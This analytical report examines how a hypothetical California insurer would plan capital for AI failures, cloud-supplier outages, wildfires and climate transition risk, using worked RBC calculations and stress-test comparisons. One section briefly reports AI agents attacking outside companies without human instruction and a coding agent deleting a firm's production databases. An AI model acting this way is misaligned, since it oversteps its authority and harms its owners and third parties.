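The example insurer has 3,000 cyber policies, and 10% of those customers depend on the failed supplier. If their claims average $100,000, the insurer's loss is:

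3,000 × 10% × $100,000 = $30 million

Before tax and reinsurance, the insurer's capital falls from $300 million to $270 million, and its RBC ratio from 400% to 360%. This drop is twice its cut-off for a material risk. If the policies bring in $4,000 each per year, or $12 million in total, the insurer has lost the equivalent of two and a half years of cyber premium in little more than a day.

The length of the outage and the number of connected customers matter most. (For simplicity, the table treats all the customers as the same size.)

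| Scenario | Insurer's loss | RBC ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 30-hour outage, 10% of customers affected | $30 million | 360% |
| Outage ends within 10 hours | None | 400% |
| Waiting period of 24 hours | $9 million | 388% |
| Reinsurer pays half of every claim | $15 million | 380% |
| 72-hour outage | $93 million | 276% |
| 72-hour outage, each claim capped at $200,000 | $60 million | 320% |
| 30-hour outage, half of customers affected | $150 million | 200% |

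The 72-hour outage is worse than it looks from its ratio alone. The $93 million loss is about 23% of the insurer's $400 million in premium. If claims and expenses would otherwise have been 98% of premium, the loss would raise them to 121%, enough to trigger the trend test and require a recovery plan.

Insurers already file a Cybersecurity Insurance Coverage Supplement by April 1 each year, according to the filing checklist in the California Department of Insurance's *Property & Casualty Insurers*. But premium and claims totals don't show how many customers share a supplier. An insurer could add a list of the ten suppliers its cyber customers use most, with the number of policies and the total limits that depend on each.

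### Estimates for the whole industry

Recent outages have cost insurers less than many expected. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers in July 2024, the modeling firm CyberCube estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion. It estimated $38 million to $581 million for the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025. Waiting periods probably reduced these later losses, because Amazon restored most services within a day. By comparison, the global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to a Munich Re estimate in Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

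Estimated losses from hypothetical events are much larger. In 2018, Lloyd's of London and the modeling firm AIR estimated that insurers would lose $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion if a leading cloud company went offline in the United States for three to six days. Far more businesses have bought cyber cover since then, so the same outage would probably cost insurers more today. In 2023, the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter compared commercial models and found that their estimates of a once-in-200-years cyber loss ranged from roughly $16 billion to $33 billion worldwide, or 1 to 2.5 times annual premiums at the time.

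The example insurer's $30 million loss is near the top of that range as a share of its cyber premium. Such a loss may still be more likely than once in 200 years for this insurer, because a company with 3,000 policies can easily have too many customers who use the same supplier, while the market as a whole is more spread out. Nobody has been able to check these models against a real catastrophe. Because they can disagree by a factor of two, an insurer should run more than one or test a loss twice as large as its model's result. With a $60 million loss, the example insurer's ratio would be 320%.

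### Attacks that use AI

AI can reduce the time and skill an attack takes, which could make it profitable for criminals to target businesses that were once too small to be worth attacking. *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn* (Snape, 2026) reported that concern in July. The broker Aon has forecast that nearly 20% of cyberattacks will involve generative AI by 2027, according to Claims Journal. That share doesn't show how much total losses will rise, because criminals may use AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. According to headlines in the same publication, human causes were still behind most cyber losses in the first half of 2026, and the average cost of a data breach has reached a record $5 million.

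Suppose that in an ordinary year 2% of the example insurer's 3,000 cyber customers make a claim, at an average of $80,000. Those 60 claims cost $4.8 million, or 40% of the $12 million in premium. If AI makes claims 50% more frequent and 25% more expensive, the insurer pays 90 claims of $100,000, or $9 million. That is 75% of premium, and the cyber business would probably lose money after expenses.

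But the extra $4.2 million is well below the insurer's cut-off, and the insurer can raise its prices when policies renew, so a gradual rise in ordinary attacks is mostly a pricing problem. AI would threaten solvency more directly if it made a long failure at a shared supplier more likely. If the chance of the $30 million outage rose from 1% to 3% a year, the average annual cost would increase by only $600,000, but the chance of at least one such outage between 2027 and 2050 would rise from about 21% to 52%. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses and restore systems faster, so insurers shouldn't assume that the risk will only grow.

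### AI agents that act outside their instructions

By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on outside companies without direct human instruction. The incidents caused no reported damage, according to Claims Journal. Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies as AI agents took on more tasks on their own.

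Most policies assume that a loss begins with a security event, such as an intruder gaining access. But an AI agent can cause a loss using access that its owner gave it. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted production databases at PocketOS Software in April 2026. Such a business may lose income and have to pay to restore data, as it would after an attack. If its policy requires unauthorized access, however, the insurer could refuse to pay. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, which would give the business a better case.

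So far, insurers have mostly clarified how their existing wording applies to AI rather than excluding it. QBE still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, and its head of cyber, Serene Davis, called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". That view is reasonable for an attack that AI speeds up, but it leaves open whether insurers would cover a loss that involves no attacker.

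Some executives are discussing narrower exclusions. According to Claims Journal, Jenny Soubra of Verisk Underwriting Solutions said one concern is that a single AI model or platform could contribute to losses at many organizations. If an AI agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat this as a non-cyber event, which would push the claim toward the customer's other liability policies. For an insurer that sells both kinds of policy, this would only move the loss within the company.

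Whether the risk is material can depend on unclear policy wording. Suppose 1,200 of the example insurer's 3,000 cyber policies clearly cover accidental system failures. An agent platform malfunctions at 6% of policyholders, at an average cost of $200,000 each. If only those 1,200 policies cover the malfunction, the insurer pays 72 claims, or $14.4 million, just under its cut-off for materiality. If courts decide that all 3,000 do, it pays 180 claims, or $36 million. The insurer should use the larger figure in its planning until it has rewritten the policies.

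An insurer also needs better information from customers. In a survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders, 40.7% said an AI agent had led to a security incident at their organization (Hinton, 2026, *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents*). Among those extremely confident that they could find all their agents, 49% reported an incident, compared with 17% of the least confident. Companies may have become confident because they improved their controls after an incident, or the least confident may have failed to notice theirs. The security company RSA sponsored the survey, which covered only organizations with at least 2,500 employees. The reported incidents were not necessarily insured losses.

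Even so, a customer's rating of its own controls looks like a poor basis for pricing insurance. RSA's chief executive, Greg Nelson, advised underwriters to "ask for evidence instead of ratings". For AI agents, that evidence could be a list of what each agent can change or delete, and the date the customer last restored its data from a backup.

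## Assessing climate risks and running stress tests

Stress tests are optional for AI and cyberattacks, but an insurer above the $50 million threshold must run them for its material climate risks, with results through 2030, 2040 and 2050. In its June notice in the California Office of Administrative Law's register, the Department reasoned that insurers can't rely on past data alone for risks that are still emerging.

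### How each kind of climate risk causes losses

An acute risk is a single event such as a wildfire, so the main question is how its cost compares with the insurer's reinsurance and capital.

A chronic risk grows over years, and an insurer that sells one-year policies can raise its prices along the way. Its losses then depend on how far prices lag behind costs. Suppose storm and heat claims cost the example insurer $30 million a year now and grow by 2% a year after inflation. By 2050 they will cost about $48 million. If prices lag by one year, the insurer will collect about $1 million too little in 2050. If approval for higher prices takes five years, the shortfall will be $4.6 million, with a similar one every year. An insurer that has made 25-year loans on coastal buildings has less room to adjust, because it can't reprice those loans as the sea rises.

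Transition risk affects most insurers mainly through their investments, although those that cover energy companies could also lose premiums. In its July 2026 letter, Public Citizen cited an estimate by the campaign group Insure Our Future that some of the largest US insurers, including Chubb and AIG, collect more than $500 million a year in premiums from fossil fuel companies. The June version of the rule also requires stress tests of transition scenarios, so a wildfire test alone would not be enough for an insurer with a material transition risk.

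The October 2025 draft from the California Department of Insurance gives examples of catastrophes that could damage an insurer's investments. They include landslides, hurricanes and even earthquakes, which are not a climate risk, but they leave out wildfires. An insurer with bonds from fire-prone towns should still include wildfires, because the list is not exhaustive.

### From a scenario to a loss

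The Institute of International Finance, a trade association of large financial companies, uses the core principles of the International Association of Insurance Supervisors to distinguish stress tests from scenario analyses, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A stress test measures the financial effect of one or more factors reaching a severe level. A scenario analysis follows a combination of circumstances, such as a hotter climate together with higher building costs. Insurers need some of each to meet the planning rule, because they have to describe how the climate and economy might change and then test a severe event or price shock within that future.

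When choosing scenarios, many insurers start with those from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors. In some, governments cut emissions early and steadily; in others, they cut them late and abruptly, or hardly at all.

The choice of scenario matters less for fires and floods before 2050 than one might expect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, puts average warming in 2041–2060 at 1.6°C if emissions fall very quickly and 2.4°C if they rise steeply. The difference in 2030 is tiny. Testing the worst fire in 200 years instead of the worst in 20 will usually change an insurer's result more than switching scenarios. The choice of scenario matters a great deal for transition risk, because investors can adjust to a steady change but may suffer large losses in a sudden one.

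The insurer then translates the scenario into damage and prices. For wildfire, it can use a commercial catastrophe model, which simulates thousands of fire seasons, and make hot, dry and windy days more frequent. It also needs assumptions about where people build and how much rebuilding costs, which a scenario that changes only the weather would leave out. Public Citizen's letter cites estimates that climate change causes about $30 billion a year of insured losses worldwide, while total insured losses have exceeded $100 billion for six years in a row. Building locations and rebuilding costs must therefore explain a lot of the total.

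A transition scenario often starts with a carbon price, a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide emitted. Suppose an oil refiner earns $500 million a year and emits 4 million tons. A new price of $50 a ton would cost it $200 million a year. If it can pass half of that on to customers, its profit falls by $100 million, or 20%, and its share price might fall by about the same percentage. Its bonds would probably fall less, unless investors began to doubt that it could repay them.

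Next, the insurer applies the damage and price changes to its own policies and investments. To do this, it needs the location and rebuilding cost of each property it insures, and the issuer and maturity of each bond it holds. It then deducts what reinsurers would pay, subtracts the remaining loss from its capital and recalculates its RBC ratio.

### A wildfire test for 2030, 2040 and 2050

Suppose the example insurer tests a single wildfire of a size it expects only once in 100 years. In a hotter climate, the once-in-100-years fire is bigger. In the insurer's model, the fire destroys 300 customers' homes in 2030, 400 in 2040 and 500 in 2050. At $600,000 per home in today's money, claims are $180 million, $240 million and $300 million.

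The insurer pays the first $90 million, and its reinsurance pays up to $150 million above that. This contract is less generous than the one in the foothill county example, under which the insurer paid only the first $40 million. In the table, the insurer still has $300 million in capital and an authorized control level of $75 million.

| | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire claims | $180 million | $240 million | $300 million |
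| Reinsurance pays | $90 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| Insurer pays | $90 million | $90 million | $150 million |
| Capital left, before tax | $210 million | $210 million | $150 million |
| RBC ratio | 280% | 280% | 200% |

The insurer pays the same amount in 2030 and 2040, although the 2040 fire is a third larger. Its reinsurers pay the whole increase, but their cover runs out at $240 million, and the insurer pays any loss above that. If the insurer recorded only its own share of the losses, an examiner would see no change for ten years and then a sudden jump.

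Even the $90 million loss could narrowly trigger the trend test. If claims and expenses were 98% of premium without the loss, for example, they would rise to 120.5% with it.

In 2050 the insurer would be exactly at the 200% level, so small changes in the assumptions matter.

| Change to the 2050 test | Insurer's loss | RBC ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $150 million | 200% |
| Rebuilding costs 10% more | $180 million | 160% |
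| Bonds of towns and utilities in the area also lose $10 million | $160 million | 187% |
| Reinsurers fail to pay a fifth of what they owe | $180 million | 160% |
| Two separate fires cause $150 million of claims each | $180 million | 160% |
| Reinsurance covers another $60 million | $90 million | 280% |
| No reinsurance | $300 million | 0% |

Builders often charge more after a disaster, when thousands of owners need them at once. A 10% increase in rebuilding costs adds 20% to the insurer's loss, because the reinsurers have already reached their limit.

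The insurer can also start from its own failure and work out what would cause it, which supervisors call a reverse stress test. A fire with $450 million of claims would use up all its capital. That is 750 homes, only 50% more than in the 2050 test.

### Recording the reasons and the response

A bare table of losses would tell an examiner little. With the explanations listed in the October draft from the California Department of Insurance, the example insurer's record might look like this:

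| Item in the draft | Example insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Why it chose the scenarios | High emissions, because wildfire is its largest exposure. A sudden carbon price, because it holds energy bonds |
| Scope | All property policies and investments, except the 3% of policies without an exact address |
| Sensitivity | In 2050, a 10% rise in claims increases the insurer's own loss by 20% |
| Uncertainty | The price of reinsurance after 2030, and how fires spread between houses in dense suburbs |
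| Resilience | The ratio stays at 200% or more for a single fire with claims of up to $300 million |
| Planned response | Extend reinsurance to $300 million before 2040, and limit new policies in three counties |
| Capacity to adapt | Most policies renew every year, but the commissioner must approve new rates |

An insurer should state its reasons for choosing a scenario before it sees the result, or at least record when it did each. Otherwise, an examiner can't tell whether the insurer tested a severe fire and found it could absorb the loss, or chose a fire because it could absorb the loss.

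Several of these items closely match the International Sustainability Standards Board's climate reporting standard, under which companies also report on their resilience, main uncertainties and capacity to adapt. An insurer whose parent company reports under that standard may be able to reuse some of the parent's text, but it will still need results for its own capital.

### What the Los Angeles fires add

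In January 2025, the Palisades and Eaton fires destroyed more than 16,000 buildings in and around Los Angeles. The reinsurers Munich Re and Swiss Re each estimated insured losses at about $40 billion. An insurer responsible for half a percent of that would have had $200 million in claims, more than the example insurer projects for a once-in-100-years fire in 2030. If the example insurer had a similar share of the market in dense suburbs near wild land, its 2030 test would look too mild.

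The fires also showed how much an insurer's losses can depend on the wording of its reinsurance contract. In February 2025, the California insurer Mercury estimated its claims at $1.6 billion to $2 billion. Its reinsurance covered about $1.3 billion above the first $150 million for each event. If claims were $1.8 billion and the two fires counted as one event, Mercury would pay about $500 million. If they counted as two and neither exceeded the limit, it would pay $300 million, plus any extra premium to restore its cover. For the example insurer, by contrast, two events were worse than one. An insurer has to calculate both cases, because either can produce the larger loss.

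Insurers also had to contribute to claims on policies they hadn't sold. The FAIR Plan, California's insurer of last resort, ran short of money after the fires and charged the state's property insurers $1 billion, in proportion to their market share. The insurers could ask to recover half of their share from their own customers. A company with half a percent of the market would owe $5 million even if none of its customers lost a home, and a stress test based only on its own policies would miss that cost.

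### The $40 billion estimate of investment losses

The Department's estimate of up to $40 billion is about the same size, but it measures transition losses. According to Public Citizen, the estimate comes from a February 2024 study, *The hidden cost of delaying climate action for West Coast insurance markets*, and covers investments in power, oil, gas, coal and car companies.

As its title indicates, the study deals with West Coast insurance markets and the cost of delay, so the figure is not a forecast of what will happen or an estimate for the 106 domestic insurers that the planning rule affects. It also isn't the total climate risk to insurers' investments, because the list of industries leaves out property loans and the bonds of towns that might burn or flood.

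The list of industries is more useful to a single insurer than the total, because the insurer's holdings may not be average. The average loss implied by the study would be immaterial for the example insurer. But if it had $80 million in the five industries, about 9% of its assets, and those holdings lost a quarter of their value, it would lose $20 million. That is above its $15 million cut-off for a material risk and would reduce its ratio to 373%.

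### Tests in Britain, France and the Netherlands

The California Department of Insurance did not name the foreign exercises it drew on, but three of the five countries it credited in June ran tests with very different designs.

In 2021, the Bank of England asked large banks and insurers to project their losses over 30 years in three scenarios, in which governments acted early, acted late or took no further action. The last scenario reached 3.3°C of warming and moved damage expected after 2050 into the test period, because the worst of it would otherwise have fallen outside the 30 years. Participants had to assume that their businesses stayed as they were at the end of 2020. In the scenario without further action, general insurers' average annual losses rose by about 50% in Britain and 70% in the United States. The Bank did not use the results to set capital requirements.

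An insurer may need to test for an increase in average losses as well as for one severe fire, the scenario the example insurer tested. If that insurer's weather claims now average $40 million a year, a 70% increase would add $28 million annually, or 7% of its premium. That could make a profitable business unprofitable without any record-breaking disaster.

France's supervisor, the ACPR, which is part of the Banque de France, ran a voluntary pilot in 2020 that also looked ahead to 2050. It let companies adapt after 2025, for example by raising prices or moving their investments. Claims were projected to rise five- or sixfold in the worst-affected parts of France. Insurers expected to need premium increases of 130% to 200% over 30 years to cover the losses. That is only 2.8% to 3.7% a year, but customers would have to keep buying insurance whose price had more than doubled, and many might not,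 especially where claims rise most.

The Dutch central bank's 2018 test focused on transition risk and looked only five years ahead. The bank calculated the losses itself from data on institutions' assets. In the most severe scenario, governments raised the price of carbon by $100 a ton while renewable energy technology advanced rapidly, and Dutch insurers lost up to 11% of the value of the assets tested.

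The same percentage loss on the example insurer's $900 million in assets would be $99 million, which would bring its ratio to 268%. But the Dutch bank used market prices, while the example insurer reports most of its bonds at amortized cost, so the insurer should record the loss on both bases.

Based on the British and French designs, an insurer could run each test twice, first with the business held fixed and then with planned responses such as higher prices or fewer policies in risky areas. The difference between the two results shows how much the insurer relies on those responses.

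### What the rule takes from the IAIS

In April 2025, after four consultations, the IAIS (2025) published the guidance behind the planning rule, a paper on how supervisors can apply the IAIS's core principles to climate risk. It replaced a 2021 paper, according to Asia Insurance Review's *IAIS publishes comprehensive Application Paper on the supervision of climate-related risks* (2025). Such papers explain the principles without adding requirements, so California insurers' duties come only from the state's own rule.

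The rule takes the same general approach as the IAIS. Insurers use scenarios to look ahead, consider physical and transition risks, and apply the results to their strategy and risk management.

The IAIS gives insurers less help in choosing scenarios. When some respondents to its consultation asked which ones to use, it replied in *Resolution of consultation comments on Draft Application Paper on scenario analysis* (2025) that this was outside the paper's scope. An insurer that tests only a mild fire therefore can't defend that choice by citing the IAIS.

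California's October draft doesn't ask for a reverse stress test, which the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) includes in its core principles. This test takes very little extra work once an insurer has built the ordinary one, and it would show an examiner how close the company is to failure.

A stress test can also cover the market as a whole. The IAIS sees good grounds for using scenarios to study how climate losses at insurers could spread to the rest of the financial system. In its public presentation of its *Application Paper on the supervision of climate-related risks in the insurance sector* (2025), it urges supervisors to understand the size of the sector's exposure. California will struggle to do this if insurers choose their own scenarios, because the Department can't sensibly add one company's loss from a 1-in-100-year fire to another's loss from a 1-in-20-year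 flood. The Bank of England avoided this problem by giving every participant the same scenarios. The Department could set one or two common scenarios and still let insurers add their own.

### The criticism of standard scenarios

In their November 2025 letter, Public Citizen and the Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund argued that the leading scenarios, including those of the NGFS, underestimate climate risk. The groups said the scenarios rely on unproven technologies and don't adequately include tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which a change becomes much faster or hard to reverse. A burned forest that never grows back is a local example. The groups worried that mild results would give insurers and examiners "a false sense of comfort".

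Abrupt change matters especially to insurers because their contracts also have thresholds. In the wildfire example, claims rise by a steady $60 million each decade, but the insurer's own loss stays flat and then jumps by two-thirds. If the climate also changed abruptly, the 2050 fire might come in 2030, before the insurer had bought more reinsurance. A scenario with a smooth rise in average temperature would not include that possibility.

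Supervisors have started to add short-term scenarios. After its pilot, France ran a second exercise for insurers that included a scenario in which extreme weather is followed by a shock to financial markets, all within five years. In May 2025, the NGFS published its first short-term scenarios, including one with a series of disasters and another with a sudden change in climate policy. An insurer that uses only the older, long-term scenarios would miss these improvements.

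Insurers object instead that climate scenario analysis still relies on many estimates and assumptions and that the data need to improve substantially, as the IIF (2024) argued in its response to the IAIS's *Draft Application Paper on climate risk scenario analysis in the insurance sector* (2023). Evidence for this comes from a Federal Reserve pilot exercise, in which even the largest US banks "faced significant data and modeling challenges", as Public Citizen points out in its letter.

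Public Citizen agrees that the tests can't produce precise loss estimates. It wants insurers to report wide margins of error, tell examiners what their models assume, and describe in words the effects they can't calculate. That seems more useful than waiting for better data. An insurer selling policies in fire-prone suburbs already judges the risk when it sets its prices, even if it never writes that judgment down.

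The tests are still useful for decisions that don't need a precise forecast. Toronto Centre, which trains financial supervisors, says in its guide *Stress Testing and Climate Change* that the tests are meant to help companies develop strategies that meet customers' needs without taking on too much risk.

The example insurer now knows that its reinsurance runs out at $240 million. Suppose it could buy another $60 million of cover for $2 million a year, or 0.5% of its premium. If the chance of a fire that large is 1.5% a year, the reinsurer would pay out less than $900,000 a year on average, which is less than half the price of the cover. But the extra cover would keep the insurer's ratio at 280% instead of 200% after the 2050 fire. Managers can judge whether that protection is worth the price even if they doubt the fire would happen in 2050. They could also decide to stop adding homes in the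 riskiest counties once a single fire could destroy more than 400 of the homes they insure.

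## Projecting capital needs to 2030, 2040 and 2050

The example insurer could pay for any one of a faulty AI model, a long outage at a shared supplier or the 2040 wildfire and still have a risk-based capital (RBC) ratio of at least 280%. But the same capital has to cover all three, so the insurer also needs to know how much would be left if they happened close together.

The October 2025 draft from the California Department of Insurance gives no method for combining separate risks, and neither does the June 2026 summary in the California Office of Administrative Law's register. Each insurer has to choose a method and be ready to defend it.

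### Three losses in one year

The simplest method is to add up the losses and subtract the total from capital. The wildfire costs the insurer the same in 2030 as in 2040, so one column covers both years.

| | 2030 or 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty AI model | $40 million | $40 million |
| Supplier outage | $30 million | $30 million |
| Wildfire, after reinsurance | $90 million | $150 million |
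| Combined loss | $160 million | $220 million |
| Capital left | $140 million | $80 million |
| RBC ratio | 187% | 107% |

In 2040, the worst pair of losses, the fire and the faulty model, would leave the ratio at 227%, still above 200%. The insurer would have to submit a recovery plan only if all three losses occurred together. In 2050, the fire alone would bring the ratio to 200%, and any other loss would lower it further. At 107%, the commissioner would examine the company and order corrections, and could take control after a further loss of just over $5 million.

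The table leaves out tax and new profits, keeps the authorized control level at $75 million and puts every loss in the same year. Its 2040 and 2050 figures also use AI and cyber losses estimated for today's customers.

A tax deduction would help a little. If the insurer could deduct the whole 2040 loss at the 21% federal rate, the loss would shrink to about $126 million and the ratio would be 231%. But the insurer would need enough taxable profit to use a deduction that large, and it has just lost more than half its capital.

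The table leaves out growth as well as profits, so it is less pessimistic than it would be if it left out profits alone. If the insurer grows by 3% a year, its authorized control level will be about $113 million in 2040, and it will need $454 million of capital to stay at 400% of that level. To reach that amount, it must keep about $11 million of profit a year. If it pays that money to its owners instead, it will be weaker in 2040 than the table shows.

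The losses would also raise the control level. If it were $90 million instead of $75 million, the ratio would be 156% in 2040 and 89% in 2050.

### How timing and correlation change the answer

Suppose the insurer normally keeps $20 million of profit a year and the three losses come three years apart. The fire cuts its capital to $210 million. Three years of profit raise it to $270 million, the outage cuts it to $240 million, and three more years of profit restore it to $300 million. The faulty model then cuts it to $260 million, a ratio of 347%. The insurer loses the same $160 million, but its ratio never falls below 280%.

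AI claims might be spread out over time, since a client can take years to notice a wrong figure and sue. Even if a lawsuit moves slowly, the insurer can still take a sudden loss, because it has to set up a reserve as soon as it can estimate what it will owe.

If the AI failure, the outage and the fire are unrelated, all three would occur in the same year about once in 200,000 years, far less often than the 1 in 200 standard that the insurer uses for materiality. The earlier examples gave the AI failure a 5% chance each year and the outage 1%, and the fire is a once-in-100-years event.

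Some of the losses could share a cause, though. A cloud company that also runs the AI model could cause both the outage and the wrong figures. If every outage came with an AI failure, the chance of all three events would rise to 1 in 10,000. A link between wildfires and AI failures is less plausible. But a large fire would leave the insurer weak for several years, and the chance of all three events within a three-year period is about 1 in 8,000 even if they are unrelated.

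Insurers often deal with this by choosing a correlation for each pair of risks, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always move together. They square each loss, add the squares, then add twice the product of each pair multiplied by its correlation, and take the square root. With a correlation of 0.5 between AI and cyber losses and 0.25 between each of those and wildfire, the 2040 total is:

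√(40² + 30² + 90² + 2×0.5×40×30 + 2×0.25×40×90 + 2×0.25×30×90) = 122

Suppose managers want a ratio of at least 300% after the 2040 losses, because a property-casualty insurer above that level can't trigger the trend test. They would need $225 million left. If the losses simply add up, they would have $140 million, so they need another $85 million today.

| Assumption for 2040 | Combined loss | RBC ratio | Extra capital to stay at 300% |
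|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated risks | $103 million | 263% | $28 million |
| Partly related risks | $122 million | 237% | $47 million |
| All three losses in full | $160 million | 187% | $85 million |

The correlations in the middle row are guesses, and four years of widespread AI use provide too little data to improve them much. The square root is also an approximation that works best when the losses are equally unlikely, and here the AI failure is five times as likely as the fire.

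The $85 million is therefore best treated as an upper limit for these three events. An insurer that reported it as its capital need, without the other rows, would be planning for all three to happen together, which is very unlikely. If it reported only $28 million, it would be assuming that its AI and cyber risks are unrelated, which is probably wrong.

Even under the mildest assumption, the insurer is at 189% in 2050. By then, the size of the fire matters more than the choice of correlation.

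### Raising capital, buying reinsurance or covering less

A company with shareholders can close an $85 million gap by selling shares or keeping profits it would have paid out. A mutual insurer, which belongs to its policyholders, has no shares to sell and depends mostly on profits. Saving the money from 2027 through 2039 would take about $6.5 million a year, or 1.6% of premium, on top of what the insurer keeps to support growth. If its owners expect a 10% return on the extra capital and the insurer earns 4% by investing it, holding that capital costs about $5 million a year.

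The insurer could buy reinsurance instead. It now pays the first $90 million of claims from a wildfire. Suppose reinsurers would pay everything above $40 million for another $6 million a year, of which the insurer would get back an average of $2 million a year in claims. This would save it $50 million in the 2040 case at a net cost of $4 million a year. If reinsurers also took half of its AI and cyber claims, it would save another $35 million and perhaps give up $1 million a year of profit on those policies. The total saving is again $85 million, at a cost of about $5 million a year.

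At these hypothetical prices, holding capital costs the same as buying reinsurance, but capital covers losses from any cause, including unforeseen ones. Reinsurance covers only the losses described in the contract, which the insurer has to renew. This is a reason to use reinsurance mainly for wildfire, which reinsurers have models to price, and to hold capital for AI losses, which a reinsurance contract may not cover as expected.

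Covering fewer homes does not always reduce the insurer's own loss. If it gave up a third of its fire-prone homes, claims from the 2040 fire would fall from $240 million to $160 million, but it would still pay the first $90 million. The whole saving would go to its reinsurers, although they might charge less in return. In 2050, when claims from the fire exceed the reinsurance, giving up a fifth of those homes would cut the insurer's own loss from $150 million to $90 million.

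Buying the extra $60 million of wildfire cover described in the previous section, for $2 million a year, would have the same effect in 2050 without leaving anyone uninsured. The insurer would then need $85 million more capital, as in the 2040 case, instead of $145 million.

### Why AI projections need a different method

Dry brush will burn in 2050 much as it does now, so a wildfire model can use known physical relationships to simulate a hotter future. The insurer can compare the model's results with actual damage after each fire season. Much is still uncertain, such as where people will build. But if the 2040 fire destroyed 300 to 500 of the homes the example insurer covers, the insurer's own loss would be $90 million to $150 million.

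Insurers can project wildfire risk partly from the brush that fuels it, but they have nothing comparable for AI. An insurer that wrote a four-year plan in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, would have missed most of the AI tools, lawsuits and policy exclusions it faces in 2026. By 2030, its customers may be using systems that nobody has designed yet to do work that people do today.

A range shows the uncertainty in these projections better than a single figure. Under the assumptions in the AI section, a faulty shared model could cost the example insurer $10 million if few firms faced claims, or $120 million if the average claim were three times as large. The high AI estimate is 12 times the low one, while the high wildfire estimate is less than twice the low one. Combined with the 2040 fire and the outage, these AI losses would leave the insurer with a risk-based capital ratio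 between 227%, which is above every action level, and 80%, at which the commissioner could take control.

A range that wide is a poor basis for a capital target, but the insurer can instead calculate how large an AI loss it could absorb before falling below the 200% level. After the 2040 fire and the outage, it would have $180 million, $30 million above that level. Managers who can't predict AI losses in 2040 may still be able to judge whether a loss of more than $30 million is plausible.

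Written scenarios can cover changes that no range of projected claims would include. The insurer might use these four for 2040, each with a sign that would suggest it is becoming more likely.

| Scenario | Effect on the example insurer | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| People still check most AI output | AI claims reach $10 million in a bad year | Customers can show who reviews the output |
| A few models do most professional work | One fault leads to claims against half of 200 firms, costing $100 million | More customers name the same model at renewal |
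| AI replaces many accounting and consulting firms | Premium shrinks faster than overheads | Firms close or merge instead of renewing |
| Investment in AI collapses | Shares and data-center bonds lose $24 million | Rating agencies downgrade data-center debt |

The scenarios also help the insurer avoid adding up losses that can't occur together. If AI has replaced most of the 200 firms by 2040, they won't face $40 million of claims.

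An early sign is useful only if the insurer has decided in advance how to respond. If a fault leads to claims against 20% of the firms, as in the earlier example, the loss reaches $30 million once 150 firms depend on one model. The insurer could set that as its limit and respond by buying reinsurance or lowering each policy's cap on AI claims. With all 200 firms on the same model, it is already over the limit.

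Counting AI claims would be a much worse indicator, because a shared model may produce none until it fails.

### Whether insurers can plan beyond five years

In the comment letter that Hilton reported, Mark Sektnan of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association objected to planning beyond the usual three to five years, because results that far ahead depend on decisions managers haven't made.

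The wildfire example gives his argument some support, because managers' decisions about reinsurance affect the result more than ten years of climate change does. The insurer's own loss stays flat between 2030 and 2040 only because of a reinsurance contract, which managers will renegotiate about a dozen times before 2040. The fire will cost the company $240 million if they let the contract lapse, and could cost $40 million if they improve it.

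Supporters of the rule reply that scenarios are meant to explore the future rather than predict it. In the California Department of Insurance's June press release, Sean Carmody, a former executive at Australia's insurance regulator, described scenario analysis as a way of "exploring a range of plausible futures" and finding weaknesses. Butch Bacani, who heads the UN Environment Programme's insurance work, argued that insurers should assess how different climate futures would affect their policies and investments. In its October 2025 invitation, the Department had already pointed out that insurers use long-term planning tools for their own purposes.

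The Department chose these endorsements for a press release, and none of them directly addresses Sektnan's point about managers. A good answer to that point is that an insurer can project what would happen if managers changed nothing, then see which decisions would alter the result most. The example insurer learns that it relies heavily on one contract, which is useful to know even if all its figures for 2040 turn out to be wrong.

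Under this defense, though, the Department can't use the 2050 scenario to show that the insurer needs exactly $145 million more capital, because the scenario only explores what might happen. It would be reasonable to use the 2030 projection to set an amount of capital, and the later ones to guide decisions that take a long time to carry out or reverse, such as buying 25-year bonds or building up a large share of one county's home insurance market.

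The objection doesn't apply to the 2030 projection. The end of 2030 is three years after the proposed deadline of January 1, 2028, so it falls within the association's own planning period.

### Fixed dates or rolling horizons

The June notice labels 2030 the short term, 2040 the medium term and 2050 the long term. These labels will go out of date. The short-term date will have passed by 2035, and in 2045 the long-term date will be five years away, which is within the range of an ordinary business plan.

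In November 2025, Public Citizen proposed that insurers run climate stress tests for 5, 10, 20 and 30 years ahead. An insurer running the tests in 2028 would test 2033, 2038, 2048 and 2058. In 2035 it would test 2040, 2045, 2055 and 2065. Public Citizen also asked insurers to repeat the tests "biannually", which strictly means twice a year, though the group may have meant every two years. Its July 2026 letter doesn't repeat either request.

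Fixed dates would let examiners compare insurers' projections more easily, because all insurers would describe the same year. In 2031 the Department could also check the projections for 2030 against what happened. Rolling horizons would allow the same check only if insurers kept their old projections. The 2040 and 2050 dates also fall on either side of California's 2045 target for carbon neutrality, which the Department mentions in the notice.

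An insurer can use both fixed dates and one that moves with each review, because the draft requires it to keep its analysis current and doesn't prevent it from adding dates. The example insurer could keep 2030, 2040 and 2050 and add a projection for ten years ahead at each review. For AI, it would make more sense to review the scenarios every year, or whenever one of the early signs passes its limit, than to add a projection for 2058.

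### Setting investment targets

The plan must also include the long-term investment targets, which in the June version cover physical climate risks and transition risks. Insurance Journal's account of the final rule mentions investments but not the targets, so insurers should check the final wording.

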